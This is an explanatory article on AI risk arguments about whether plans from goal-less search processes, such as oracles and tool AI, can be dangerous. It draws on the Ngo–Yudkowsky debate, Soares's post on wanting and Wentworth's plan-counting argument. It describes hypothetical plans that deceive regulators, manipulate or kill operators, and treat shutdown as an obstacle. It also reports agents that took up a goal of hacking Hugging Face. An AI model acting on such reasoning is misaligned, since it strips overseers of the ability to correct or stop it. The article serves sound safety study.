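# Danger from plans produced by search processes that have no goals

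## Background: plans, search and what it means to have no goal

Most arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence begin with a system that has its own goals. A smaller body of writing, much of it from online debates among AI safety researchers, concerns the plans an AI system produces and how it finds them, whether or not it has goals. Suppose a researcher asks a question-answering system for a plan to cure a disease. The system only takes in questions and prints text, and has no body, bank account or internet connection. The plan it prints would probably work, but it involves hiding the deaths in an early trial from the regulator and seizing several laboratories whose owners would refuse to cooperate. Nobody asked for these steps; they are in the plan because they make a cure more likely.

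The claim is that a powerful enough search for plans is dangerous even if no part of it has goals, because the plans that best achieve difficult outcomes may involve deception or taking power. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022) illustrates this with a lightly fictionalized conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth's character imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. He argues that most of the workable plans involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of doing so are unfriendly to human values. This would be true of the list before anyone had chosen a plan or acted on one.

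The more familiar argument starts from an agent with bad goals. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because it would tend to protect itself and acquire resources. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, summarized the version he had heard from that institute, a charity working on AI risk. According to the institute, a future AI will maximize a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and will be too powerful for people to stop. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so a utility function that wasn't chosen with great care will lead to disaster. Every step of this argument depends on the AI pursuing something, and Karnofsky proposed building one that doesn't. If the claim about plans is right, building such an AI would remove less of the danger than it seems to.

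### Terms

A *plan* is a description of actions for a person or machine to carry out in order to bring about an outcome. Turn-by-turn directions to an airport are a plan, even if nobody follows them.

A *search process* is any procedure that considers candidate plans and returns one that scores well. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which (as he understood it) considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A chess engine does this with sequences of moves. A process can also consider candidates implicitly. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then, usually, trained further on human feedback. It writes its advice word by word and may never list alternatives and reject them. But training on feedback strengthens the tendencies behind answers that human raters preferred and weakens others, so selection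 can strongly shape even an answer the model produces on its first attempt.

The *scoring function* is the rule that ranks the candidates. A route planner ranks routes by minutes of driving, and a chess engine ranks moves by the estimated chance of winning. A language model's scoring function is harder to write down, but as a first approximation it is whatever the raters tended to approve of. Engineers can also add an explicit scoring function, for instance by generating ten answers and keeping the one that a second model rates highest.

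A search can return only what counts as a candidate. Google Maps will never suggest bribing the highway authority to clear a lane, because its candidates are sequences of roads. A commenter on Raemon's post similarly argued that chess engines behave as people want because programmers can fully describe the space of moves. A request for a cure has no such boundary, because any course of action a person could write down is a candidate.

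The *strength* of a search measures how rare it is for a candidate to score at least as well as the plan the search returns. If a fraction *p* of candidates score that well, the strength is −log₂ *p* bits. A strength of 3 bits means that one candidate in eight scores at least as well, and 30 bits means about one in a billion. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) attributes the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. The number depends on the *base distribution*, the distribution candidates come from before any selection by score. A good treatment plan is far rarer among random strings of words than among oncologists' proposals, so the same plan can represent very different numbers of bits.

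*Consequentialist planning* means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, as a chess engine does when it chooses a move based on the positions it could lead to. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that a few means, such as resources and freedom from interference, are useful for very many different goals. For example, an extra queen helps with almost any plan in chess.

An *agent* picks and carries out actions over time in pursuit of an objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes agents from tools by the instructions they can take. A tool can follow "send this email", while an agent can take on "increase customer satisfaction" and work out how to do it. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. A modest example is a language model without internet access that is asked for advice about a rash. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also defines oracles as pursuing no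 goals of their own, but it is better to keep that separate, since a system could in principle have goals and pursue them through its answers.

*Tool AI* is Karnofsky's term for a system that calculates and shows options, and leaves the choice and the action to people. In his account, both a tool and an agent calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. A route planner on a phone is a tool, but the same planner is part of an agent when it is wired into a self-driving car.

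Nobody has a precise test for what counts as an agent. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, which rises with the complexity of the environment, the system's freedom to act for its user and features such as tool use. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a definition of *goal* that would let someone measure an AI system's goals as an open problem. In the meantime it recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which treats a system as if it had beliefs and goals wherever that helps to predict what it does. But this stance is very permissive. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to any set of actions, even those of Google Maps. Calling a system goal-less is therefore not very informative unless one also says what it lacks.

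### Four meanings of "goal-less"

The system may have *no lasting objective*, meaning that it does not act to bring anything about after it returns its output. It can still use a criterion during the search, as a route planner does when it minimizes driving time for a fraction of a second and then stops. The claim about plans depends only on this condition, and "goal-less" without qualification refers to it.

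The system may take *no action of its own*, so its output is only information and someone else must carry out any action. Every oracle meets this condition by definition, even one with a hidden objective.

A system may have *no memory between queries*, which makes long projects difficult but does not rule out an objective. If its fixed parameters favor one outcome, it could push towards that outcome in every answer without remembering the earlier ones.

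Finally, it may have *no stake in whether anyone carries out the plan*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this idea most fully in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their "disinterested" predictor estimates how probable statements are. Its training depends only on a fixed dataset and prior assumptions, so the effects of its answers never feed back as reward. Where a task needs agency, they put it in separate code that people can audit. Their safety argument covers only misalignment that arises inside the predictor. People could still misuse honest predictions or build the predictor into an agent.

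A route planner meets all four conditions, except perhaps for the addresses it saves. Whether a chess engine meets them depends on how it is used. An engine that analyzes a position and prints the best line also meets all four. In a match, the engine makes its own moves, and they all serve the same win until the game ends. It needs hardly any memory for this, because the position on the board contains nearly all the information it needs. It still has no stake in the sense of the fourth condition, because it scores moves on the assumption that it will play them, and nothing rewards it for getting anyone to agree.

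Chat models are harder to classify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the systems of 2025 as responding to individual prompts without maintaining objectives across interactions, and *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) does not count ChatGPT alone as agentic. Both descriptions fit a bare model, which computes nothing between messages, but they fit less well once the product around it stores notes about the user or calls tools. It is doubtful whether chat models meet the condition of having a stake. Bengio and colleagues point out that training on human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them, which favors answers that steer those people. Approving a plan is different from carrying it out, but people are more likely to follow a plan they approve of.

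A model that runs in a loop with tools fails all four conditions throughout its task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop as a cycle of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. A program called a harness keeps the loop going. The model may be the same one used in a chat window, because the objective can be in the text of the task, which the harness feeds back in at every turn. *Math for AI safety* reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human.

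| System | No lasting objective | No action of its own | No memory between queries | No stake in execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess engine, analyzing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess engine, in a match | no, until the game ends | no | nearly; the board does the work | yes |
| Chat model without tools | yes, unless training left one | yes | yes, unless the product stores notes | doubtful |
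| Model in a loop with tools | no, until the task ends | no | no | no |

Someone who sends a question and reads the reply may not know which of the last two rows applies. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) points out that systems that can direct their own work or reach an outside environment return a response to the caller just as a plain model does. The question-answering system in the medical example could meet all four conditions and still print the same plan, since none of the conditions restricts what a plan may contain.

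### Selecting and steering

Demski split what people call optimization into two clusters, selection and control. His central example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm for hard search problems. It repeatedly constructs and scores candidates, then outputs a single choice. It can try any candidate without making the others better or worse, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which flies only one path, and each correction changes which paths are still open to it. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, describes a counterpart to the missile, a device that can teleport to any point in space and back, so its user can look around until the target turns up.

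We can count a selection process's bits of optimization by comparing its output with a randomly drawn candidate. But a controller takes only one path, so counting its bits requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise.

Control does not require search. A thermostat corrects the temperature without considering alternatives, and Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats. He was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally against an explicitly represented objective. Demski worried that this definition left out some powerful systems. Search and control can also contain each other. A chess program in a match is a controller, because each move affects the game, but it finds its moves by search, which he calls the best known way to build a very powerful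 controller. A clever search, in turn, contains something like a controller, which picks the next candidate to evaluate when each evaluation takes computing time. He put all this forward tentatively and was still somewhat confused at the end of the essay.

The question-answering system in the medical example selects among plans. It can score a plan that deceives a regulator, along with a million others, without harming any regulator. The researcher who follows that plan is steering, and has only one attempt with a real regulator. The system scored the plan using a model of the world, so the plan can also fail in ways the search could not detect.

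People can combine selection and control without changing the software. Another commenter under Raemon's post considered a chess oracle. A plan that covers every reply by the opponent would be far too large to return, so a usable plan would be closer to making one move, looking at the board, and asking for another plan. Someone who does this for forty moves has made a selector part of a controller, even though the oracle still only answers questions.

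### Chronology

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a mindless device that finds harmful ways to produce the outcomes its user requests. Karnofsky proposed tool AI in May 2012, and Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser had replied by that September. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the subject in September 2021 and published the transcript in November. Raemon's post and Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* followed in 2022, the latter in April. Rob Bensinger published *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* in May 2023.

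## The argument that the danger lies in the plan

Yudkowsky described machines that have no mind but still produce what people would expect from a hostile one. He was trying to counter the natural suspicion that a system must be scheming if its plans include something a schemer would do, such as hiding deaths from a regulator.

### The Outcome Pump

The device in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the machine resets time unless that outcome occurs. Someone who points it at a coin, asks for heads and flips once will see heads.

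In the story, the user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building where their mother is trapped. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photo of her for its scanners and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and a reset is almost certain in any future where the user presses it. A burning beam falls on the user as they begin to reach for the button.

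The pump's time machine resets nearly every future in which the user presses the button, and the futures left over include one in which a beam kills the user first. A mind that wanted to stay in control might arrange the same accident, but the pump has no concept of a mother and no wish to protect itself.

If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a second-story window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky expected the list of such fixes to be almost endless, because the user has to judge every possible course of events in advance. A human rescuer doesn't need the list, since blowing up the building would never occur to them. He concluded that a device of this kind would be safe only if it shared all of the user's criteria for judging outcomes.

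The argument also has a real example from biology. Some early biologists expected that selecting groups of animals for small population size would make individuals breed less. When experimenters tried this in a laboratory, the result was cannibalism, mainly of immature females. Natural selection, like a search process without goals, has no mind, and the biologists had thought only of solutions they would have chosen themselves.

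With the pump running, an outcome's probability is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that it doesn't trigger a reset. If a fair coin has a 99% chance of a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the products are 0.5 × 0.01 and 0.5 × 0.99, so the odds are 99 to 1 for tails. The ordinary probabilities are the base distribution, and heads has a probability of one half in it, so requiring heads is a one-bit search. The pump breaks down if the user asks for something too improbable, which limits its strength.

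A worked example makes the disaster look less inevitable. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother to a spot 50 meters away, and the gas main has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding and throwing her 150 meters. If the pump accepts any future in which she ends up at least 30 meters away, a rescue by the firefighters is ten million times likelier than the explosion, though the pump would just as readily accept a future in which they carry out her body. Now suppose that every additional 10 meters makes a future ten times likelier to escape a reset. The extra 100 meters multiply the explosion's relative odds by ten billion, making it a thousand times likelier than the rescue.

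The essay doesn't specify how much a greater distance reduces the chance of a reset. In its other example, a machine that spits out money, $100 is ten times likelier than $10 to escape a reset. A rule that mild would leave a rescue by firefighters far more likely than a lethal outcome. A mindless device can therefore be lethal, depending on how strongly it favours extreme outcomes and how likely the harmless ones were to begin with.

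*Value is complex and fragile* (2012) offered the pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a super-butler that does whatever people ask. Yudkowsky has claimed less for the story. In a note he added to the essay in May 2024, he pointed out that its example isn't an AI and said his subject was how much information it takes to specify human values, which bears on what it would take to make a superintelligence want the right things. He denied that the essay was ever an argument that a superintelligence couldn't predict or understand what people value.

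### The paperclip time machine

Yudkowsky returned to mindless machines in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, moderated. In the published transcript, Yudkowsky describes an exercise he used to give people about a *paperclip maximizer*, a hypothetical AI that wants only to increase the number of paperclips. Instead of imagining it as a mind, they should imagine a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips later.

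Some of those outputs would lead to nanomachines that kill the programmers, who might otherwise have switched the machine off. Such outputs lead to more paperclips, and this fact about the world would hold even if nobody ever built a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky concluded that the danger comes from the search being strong and effective, not from the details of how it works.

The idea came from an unpublished story he wrote about time travel in a universe that has to stay consistent. Events in the story had to lead the traveler to go back and cause those same events. The people who built the time machine wouldn't have let the traveler go back, so the loop killed them. He already had human intelligence and natural selection as examples of optimization, and he said this third, fictional example made him understand the general idea.

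The time machine is stronger than any AI could be. It could in effect pick winning lottery tickets even if physical randomness decides the draw, which a superintelligence could do only by rigging the lottery. Yudkowsky used it to stop people from imagining a superintelligence as stupid. If a person can see a way to get a million paperclips, they should expect a superintelligence to get at least a million, by that route or a better one. He admitted that the exercise hadn't worked on many people.

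### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky spread the argument over many messages and asked readers not to present any one piece of it as his main argument. Its structure is roughly this:

1. An AI system's output, such as a message or a design, is an input to the world, and the world turns it into an outcome. (*Partly empirical: someone or something has to act on the output.*)
2. A scoring function ranks the outcomes. (*A definition.*)
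3. A strong search returns an input whose outcome scores high. (*A definition, but it is an empirical question whether a given AI system performs such a search.*)
4. Which inputs lead to high-scoring outcomes is a fact about the world. (*True by the way the problem is set up.*)
5. For many difficult tasks, the high-scoring inputs that a strong search is likely to return would do people serious harm. (*Empirical.*)
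6. So a strong search for a solution to such a task is dangerous, whatever does the searching. (*The conclusion.*)

The time machine is guaranteed to meet the requirement that a search return high-scoring inputs, because it scores what actually happens. An AI system scores what it predicts, and its predictions can be wrong. Soares made this point about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If someone forced a model like that to write a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would call for impossible actions and actions that undo each other. Such a plan might do damage, but the damage wouldn't come from the plan succeeding.

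A search also does not need to list alternatives. Ngo gave the example of a highly polished poem whose writer plans only a few words ahead. Yudkowsky answered that planning is only one way to succeed at a search. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, many small parts of its brain adjust, and the next time those parts point towards the mouse without the cat having considered any options. A person who inspected the neurons one by one and found no search in any of them would be wrong to conclude that the cat was not searching.

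The argument depends mostly on the claim that high-scoring inputs tend to be harmful. The time machine example only illustrates this claim, because Yudkowsky chose a scoring function that gives no credit for human survival. It can't show how common harmful plans are among the ones that work, which depends on what the set of plans looks like.

Soares gave a more general reason in notes he wrote after the debate. He asked Ngo to imagine a plan that makes whoever follows it rich and admired. Most such plans don't work. If this one works almost every time, whatever competitors do, then it must contain ways of noticing obstacles and getting around them, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding a competitor's psychological weak points. That makes it frightening whether it came from an agent, a time machine or anything else. A system that replans as it goes, with or without a human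 in the loop, also counts as a plan in this sense.

The parts of such a plan also have to work together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, loses an orange for nothing. Soares compared a plan without such waste to a laser, in which all the light points the same way. To hit a distant target, the laser has to refocus in fog and get around mirrors. People who try to shut the system down or redirect it are also obstacles to the plan, but the designers want the system to give way to them. Soares added that the mathematics that favors coherent plans doesn't determine their targets.

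That is a reason to expect trouble from plans that work across a wide range of circumstances, but a plan can be robust against competitors and still include a step at which its owner may cancel it. Soares claimed only that this is an unnatural thing to ask for, not that it is impossible. Yudkowsky agreed, and recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down and wouldn't manipulate them into doing so, but every proposal failed. He dismissed the solutions that people outside MIRI sometimes publish, saying they fail for powerful systems.

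### Ngo's objections

Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be like the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognizes objects without pursuing anything. He imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human could but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what the system selects the plans for. If a superintelligence designs nanomachines, it makes no obvious difference whether it sends the DNA sequences to a laboratory itself or a person reads them and retypes them into an email.

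Ngo guessed that the problem would be feedback, since training on people's reactions to plans favors plans that people react well to. Yudkowsky accepted that as one problem but set it aside. He argued that even if the developers get exactly the planner they ask for, it still outputs plans that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He compared asking for a planner that doesn't do this to asking for water that isn't wet, because the job people want done makes the planner consequentialist.

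The DNA example suits Yudkowsky's case because nobody can read a DNA sequence and see what it will do. Readers have a better chance of understanding a plan in ordinary language. Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, pressed this point in an exchange with Yudkowsky that November. He summarized Yudkowsky's position as the view that the plan itself is risky, even if no agent wanted what it was optimized for. Shah agreed that consequentialist reasoning is a major source of danger, but he thought that written plans raise the level of intelligence at which disaster becomes possible, because a written plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realize where it led.

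Yudkowsky wouldn't call this a significant improvement. He thought that plans powerful enough to save the world in human hands are also powerful enough to be dangerous, and that a system whose plans are weak enough to be safe is about as useful as a rock. He also rejected the phrase about no agent wanting the goal, and would have preferred to drop the word "agent". The disagreement is partly about whether there is a useful middle range of plans that are better than any people can come up with but whose consequences people can still foresee. Shah found it plausible that written plans would keep people safe up to the level of intelligence they need. He expected AI systems to improve gradually from shallow rules of thumb to real planning, and he read Yudkowsky as expecting a sharper break.

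Ngo next proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical situations. Given a situation that nobody is actually in, it outputs a plan that would work there. Ngo distinguished this from a system that is trying to achieve something in its actual situation. In his summary, the planner does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist.

Yudkowsky made his largest concession in the debate about planners when he agreed that a system could coherently care only about hypothetical problems. He thought such a system would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", because it wouldn't be optimizing the actual world. But he doubted that developers would get one by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments. Natural selection rewarded humans for reproducing but didn't produce creatures who care only about reproduction. Similarly,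 training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about them. Even if it did, a plan that would kill the operators in an imagined laboratory might also kill them in a real one.

He also thought that the difference was easy to erase. If someone describes the actual world to the planner as a hypothetical, the planner will return a plan for the actual world without any internal change. Soares raised an objection he imagined readers making, that this planner still only describes plans, whereas a dangerous agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real difference but said it amounted to one line of code, since one command is enough to pass the output to something that executes it.

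This reply is convincing about how little engineering separates the two systems, but less so about how dangerous the planner is before anyone writes that line, and on that point Yudkowsky's concession has some weight. A planner used only on imaginary factories never receives a description of its operators, so a plan for manipulating them is unlikely to score well. To get useful work out of it, however, its operators will want to ask about real factories.

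Ngo then suggested that a plan might have a large part that cooperates with whoever carries it out and a small adversarial part. He accepted that the two wouldn't be different in kind, or separable. Developers might train the system to return only a short, high-level description, or to spend 99% of its effort on the problem itself and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky compared this to trying to keep only the good part of a potion. He argued that for the paperclip time machine, making paperclips and deceiving the people nearby are both outputs that lead to paperclips. He also said that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be too small for the system ever to complete the thought.

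He also thinks that keeping the plan short wouldn't make it safer. He could easily write a safe program that prints a high-level plan for saving the world, such as a message telling Ngo to save it. The danger depends on how much work it takes to find the plan. If a short plan would succeed and no human could have thought of it, the system must have understood a great deal about the world to find it, and it could have used that understanding for something else.

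Ngo asked how much reward a system that designs nanomachines would gain from learning to model people, compared with getting better at designing them. If it would gain very little, training should mostly leave that skill out. Yudkowsky replied that humans were rewarded for chipping flint axes and outwitting each other, not for building reactors, yet the abilities they gained carried over to nuclear power. Ngo thought this depended on humans passing on very little knowledge through their genes, so that each generation has to learn almost everything anew, and they didn't pursue the point further.

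Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky had an experiment to appeal to, and Yudkowsky was claiming less than Ngo first thought. Ngo wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, no training method produces the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the methods people would come up with first, in the few months or years before somebody else destroyed the world.

Ngo had opened the debate with the idea behind all of these proposals, that people might build AI that understands much more than humans but is much less agentic. He argued that humans seek power because evolution trained them in environments that rewarded it, and that a network trained on mathematics or science gets no such training. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning while showing little agency. He also imagined an AI scientist that does excellent work for a few days and then loses track of what it's doing, because nobody trained it to have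 a long memory.

Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Such a system is possible in principle, but the two skills are so similar that ordinary training will produce both. He agreed that limiting a system's memory, as in the example of the forgetful scientist, was a sensible precaution, but not a sufficient one. He pointed out that Transformer-XL, an earlier language model, trained on stretches of text about 380 words or word pieces long and then worked on stretches of about 4,000.

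Yudkowsky made an exception for mathematics. An AI that is superhuman at proving theorems might well work by combining many shallow patterns with a deep search, without ever becoming agentic, and if one machine-checked proof could save the world, he would have made that his plan at once. He considered science more dangerous because it involves guessing at the causes of observations and designing experiments. Designing an experiment already means searching for a setup that has particular consequences in the world. Ngo thought this ability comes in degrees and that a system could have a little of it. Yudkowsky thought a small amount would not be enough for the tasks he had in mind.

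### Whether a strong planner can lack goals

The debate left three positions on goal-less planners. Ngo holds that people can build them and that they are much safer than agents, at least up to and somewhat beyond the human level. Yudkowsky, in his reply about the hypothetical planner, holds that they are possible but one small change away from being dangerous. The third position is that nobody should expect them at all, because whatever makes a system good at difficult plans also makes it behave as if it wanted something. Yudkowsky could consistently hold both the second and third positions, because goal-less planners could be possible even if training is unlikely to produce them.

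Soares argued for the last position in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He was responding to people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much and thought this should change the minds of those who had predicted agents. By his definition, an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. The definition doesn't require feelings or any particular internal mechanism. In an example he borrowed from Yudkowsky, nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might think so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

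The AI models of 2023 were poor at long projects, such as large, novel engineering work, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares claimed that these were more or less the same fact. Long projects run into surprises, and a system that switches to a new target after each surprise won't finish. A system that does finish keeps returning to the same target, which is what he means by wanting it. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to get good at long tasks without also showing more of this kind of wanting.

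He also claimed, while admitting he gave even less argument for it, that the AI might not want what its developers trained it for. Early humans, for example, behaved as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but humans later invented birth control. If the AI is also very good at getting around obstacles, people who try to shut it down are one more obstacle for it to get around.

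Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that Soares had overstated the connection. He considered a system that answers well when asked how to get as much of X as possible. To find out whether the system wants X, he suggested asking it the same question about Y. If it answers equally well, it may only be good in general at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

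A language model connected to tools will keep working around obstacles to whatever its prompt asks for, so under Soares's definition it wants that outcome. But anyone can change what it wants by changing the prompt, and arguments for AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's conclusion was convincing mostly because Soares switched between these two senses of wanting. He did expect more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably comes with it.

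One commenter answered Christiano with an older argument by Soares that the world is too complicated for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. A research program that specified a response to every possible experimental result would be impossibly large, so a usable plan has to include something that reasons about results as they come in. An oracle asked for a very difficult plan can therefore only fail, return a plan that involves running a reasoner in real time, or ask for constant updates and return one inscrutable action at a time. In the last two cases, Soares argued, people have to trust the reasoner or the oracle, and calling it an oracle only makes them feel better.

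Another commenter saw no reason why people couldn't keep asking. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person rates how promising each hour of its work looks. The project might succeed even though the AI only ever tries to do things that look promising to the rater. The commenter compared this to corporations, which achieve long-term goals that many of their employees don't care about. An objector replied that corporations do depend on what their employees want, since employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that these wants can be short-term, and that how far ahead a want reaches matters a lot to how dangerous it is.

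The same participants disagreed about what to examine. A language model's inputs and outputs may show no sign of wanting, while the whole system, including the program that keeps prompting the model for the next step, may clearly be pursuing something. One commenter under the post argued that pressure to make such systems more effective will keep increasing their responsibility for overcoming obstacles, and could eventually produce dangerous optimization without anyone training a neural network that has goals of its own. This argument is closer than Soares's to the claim that the danger lies in the plan.

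One commenter replied that the goals in such a system come from a prompt and a program that people wrote and can read, so there is no hidden objective. The commenter added that this would stop being true if most of the system's ability came from heavy *reinforcement learning*, which is training that rewards success at tasks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description only in part, because their goal came from another agent.

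Several people objected that making a plan for something is different from wanting it. One pointed out that he could make plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that he would still want something, such as to win the argument, and that an AI able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, though its main goal was unlikely to be answering questions. The analogy between humans and AI is weak, since humans had goals long before they could answer hard questions.

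A chess engine is a better test case, because it makes excellent long plans but does nothing to stop someone from flipping over the board. Soares had counted chess as a limited form of wanting, since the engine steers the game to checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Both descriptions are accurate, and together they imply that an AI can work very persistently around one kind of obstacle and not respond at all to another. The two sides disagree about how far this carries over to AI systems that plan in the real world.

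A commenter who defended oracles asked why training would produce wanting in a system that can't affect the data it trains on. The commenter argued that such a system could describe how to design and build a fusion power plant without steering the world towards any outcome. Someone replied that an oracle that can design a working power plant has to anticipate obstacles and revise its plans at least as well as an agent, because it can't observe what happens and adapt. On this view, wanting in the behaviorist sense is the wrong thing to look for, since it depends on how an AI is connected to the world, and the underlying thinking could be much the same however the AI is connected.

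An otherwise critical review of the post, written for LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2023, accepted the link between long tasks and persistence but named three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and put integrity first whenever the two conflict. Its persistence could take a form that doesn't extend to acting against the people in charge. Or people could avoid building AI that carries out long projects on its own, for example by using oracles. The reviewer didn't claim that any of these would be easy.

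Few people proposed ways to test these claims. One commenter estimated a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that judges, not knowing which were AI-written, liked at least as much as a random novel from an American bookstore. The commenter expected this to be possible without general goal-directedness. Others replied that the real disagreement was over whether such a system would still be a tool, and that nobody knew how to measure that.

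*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) provides some indirect evidence for Soares's view that success on long tasks and adjusting to obstacles go together. The researchers suspected that abilities such as persistence and adaptability come before success on long tasks, and they built simple tests of these abilities. Scores on an adaptability test, which they adapted from developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, and three other simple tests had correlations above 0.8. The researchers called the results preliminary. Christiano could accept them, because the tests don't measure whether a model keeps the same target when someone changes the prompt.

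## Which plans a strong search selects

Wentworth gave a reason to expect that harmful plans are common among the plans that work on difficult tasks, which Yudkowsky's fictional machines couldn't show. He gave it in the conversation behind *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which Raemon posted in January 2022.

### Counting the plans

Wentworth's character imagines a list of possible cancer plans. Most of the workable plans on it gather resources, because getting things done takes power, and they do so without regard for what people value. Most also rely on consequentialist planning along the way.

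He expects plans to disregard human values because those values are complicated. A process that does whatever leads to some outcome is fairly simple to specify, but one that also respects human values takes many more bits, and each added bit halves the set of plans that qualify. Suppose an acceptable plan has to meet twenty requirements, such as not lying to patients, and half of all ways of gathering resources meet each one, independently of the others. Then only about one way in a million meets all twenty. Real requirements overlap, since a plan that avoids lying to patients is probably also less likely to steal from them, so the true fraction would be larger.

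The character thinks that people who put their hopes in oracles imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding perhaps half of them reasonable. He thinks that nearly all possible plans would fail, and that the vast majority of those that would work are hostile to human values.

A long argument in the comments about whether a book could teach a beginner to beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen gives some support to the claim about consequentialist planning. A book that lists the moves in advance is a plan with no planner in it. One commenter looked for an opening in which Black's replies are nearly forced, and estimated from records of past games that the first six moves would go as written about 20% of the time. Most of the game would still be left to play, and the commenter who had proposed the idea gave it up. A cancer research program can deviate from its plan in far more ways than a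 chess game can.

However, whether most plans that are likely to work rely on consequentialist planning depends on how the plans are counted. The commenter Dweomite pointed out that for every plan of the form "build a powerful planner and leave the problem to it", there is another plan that simply lists the actions this planner would have taken. That plan may be enormously long, but it counts too. Dweomite therefore thought the claim should be about most *simple* plans that are likely to work. Another commenter, tailcalled, replied that "most" has no meaning for an infinite list until someone decides how much weight each plan gets, and that any such weighting already favors simple plans. A base distribution is one such weighting, and a different distribution can change whether most of the plans rely on consequentialist planning.

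### The odds that a working plan is harmful

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, makes the argument exact:

*odds that a successful plan is harmful = odds that a candidate is harmful × (success rate of harmful plans ÷ success rate of harmless plans)*

Suppose the base distribution is much safer than Wentworth's, with only one candidate in a thousand that would do serious harm, and that on an easy task 10% of harmful plans work and 1% of harmless plans do. Then a million candidates include 1,000 harmful plans, of which 100 succeed, and 999,000 harmless plans, of which 9,990 succeed. A search that returns one of the successful plans at random has about a 1% chance of returning a harmful one. About one candidate in a hundred succeeds, so this is a search of about 7 bits.

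Suppose that on a hard task, one in a thousand harmful plans works, but only one in a million harmless plans does. A million candidates, of which a thousand are harmful, then include on average one successful harmful plan and one successful harmless plan. About half of the successful plans are harmful, although the candidates are the same as before. Since two candidates in a million succeed, the search has a strength of about 19 bits.

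These numbers are invented, and so are the ones in the last two rows of this table, which change one assumption each.

| Case | Harmful candidates | Success rate, harmful | Success rate, harmless | Harmful share of successes | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1% | about 7 bits |
| Hard task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 50% | about 19 bits |
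| Hard task, smaller advantage for harmful plans | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% | about 20 bits |
| Hard task, fewer harmful candidates | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% | about 20 bits |

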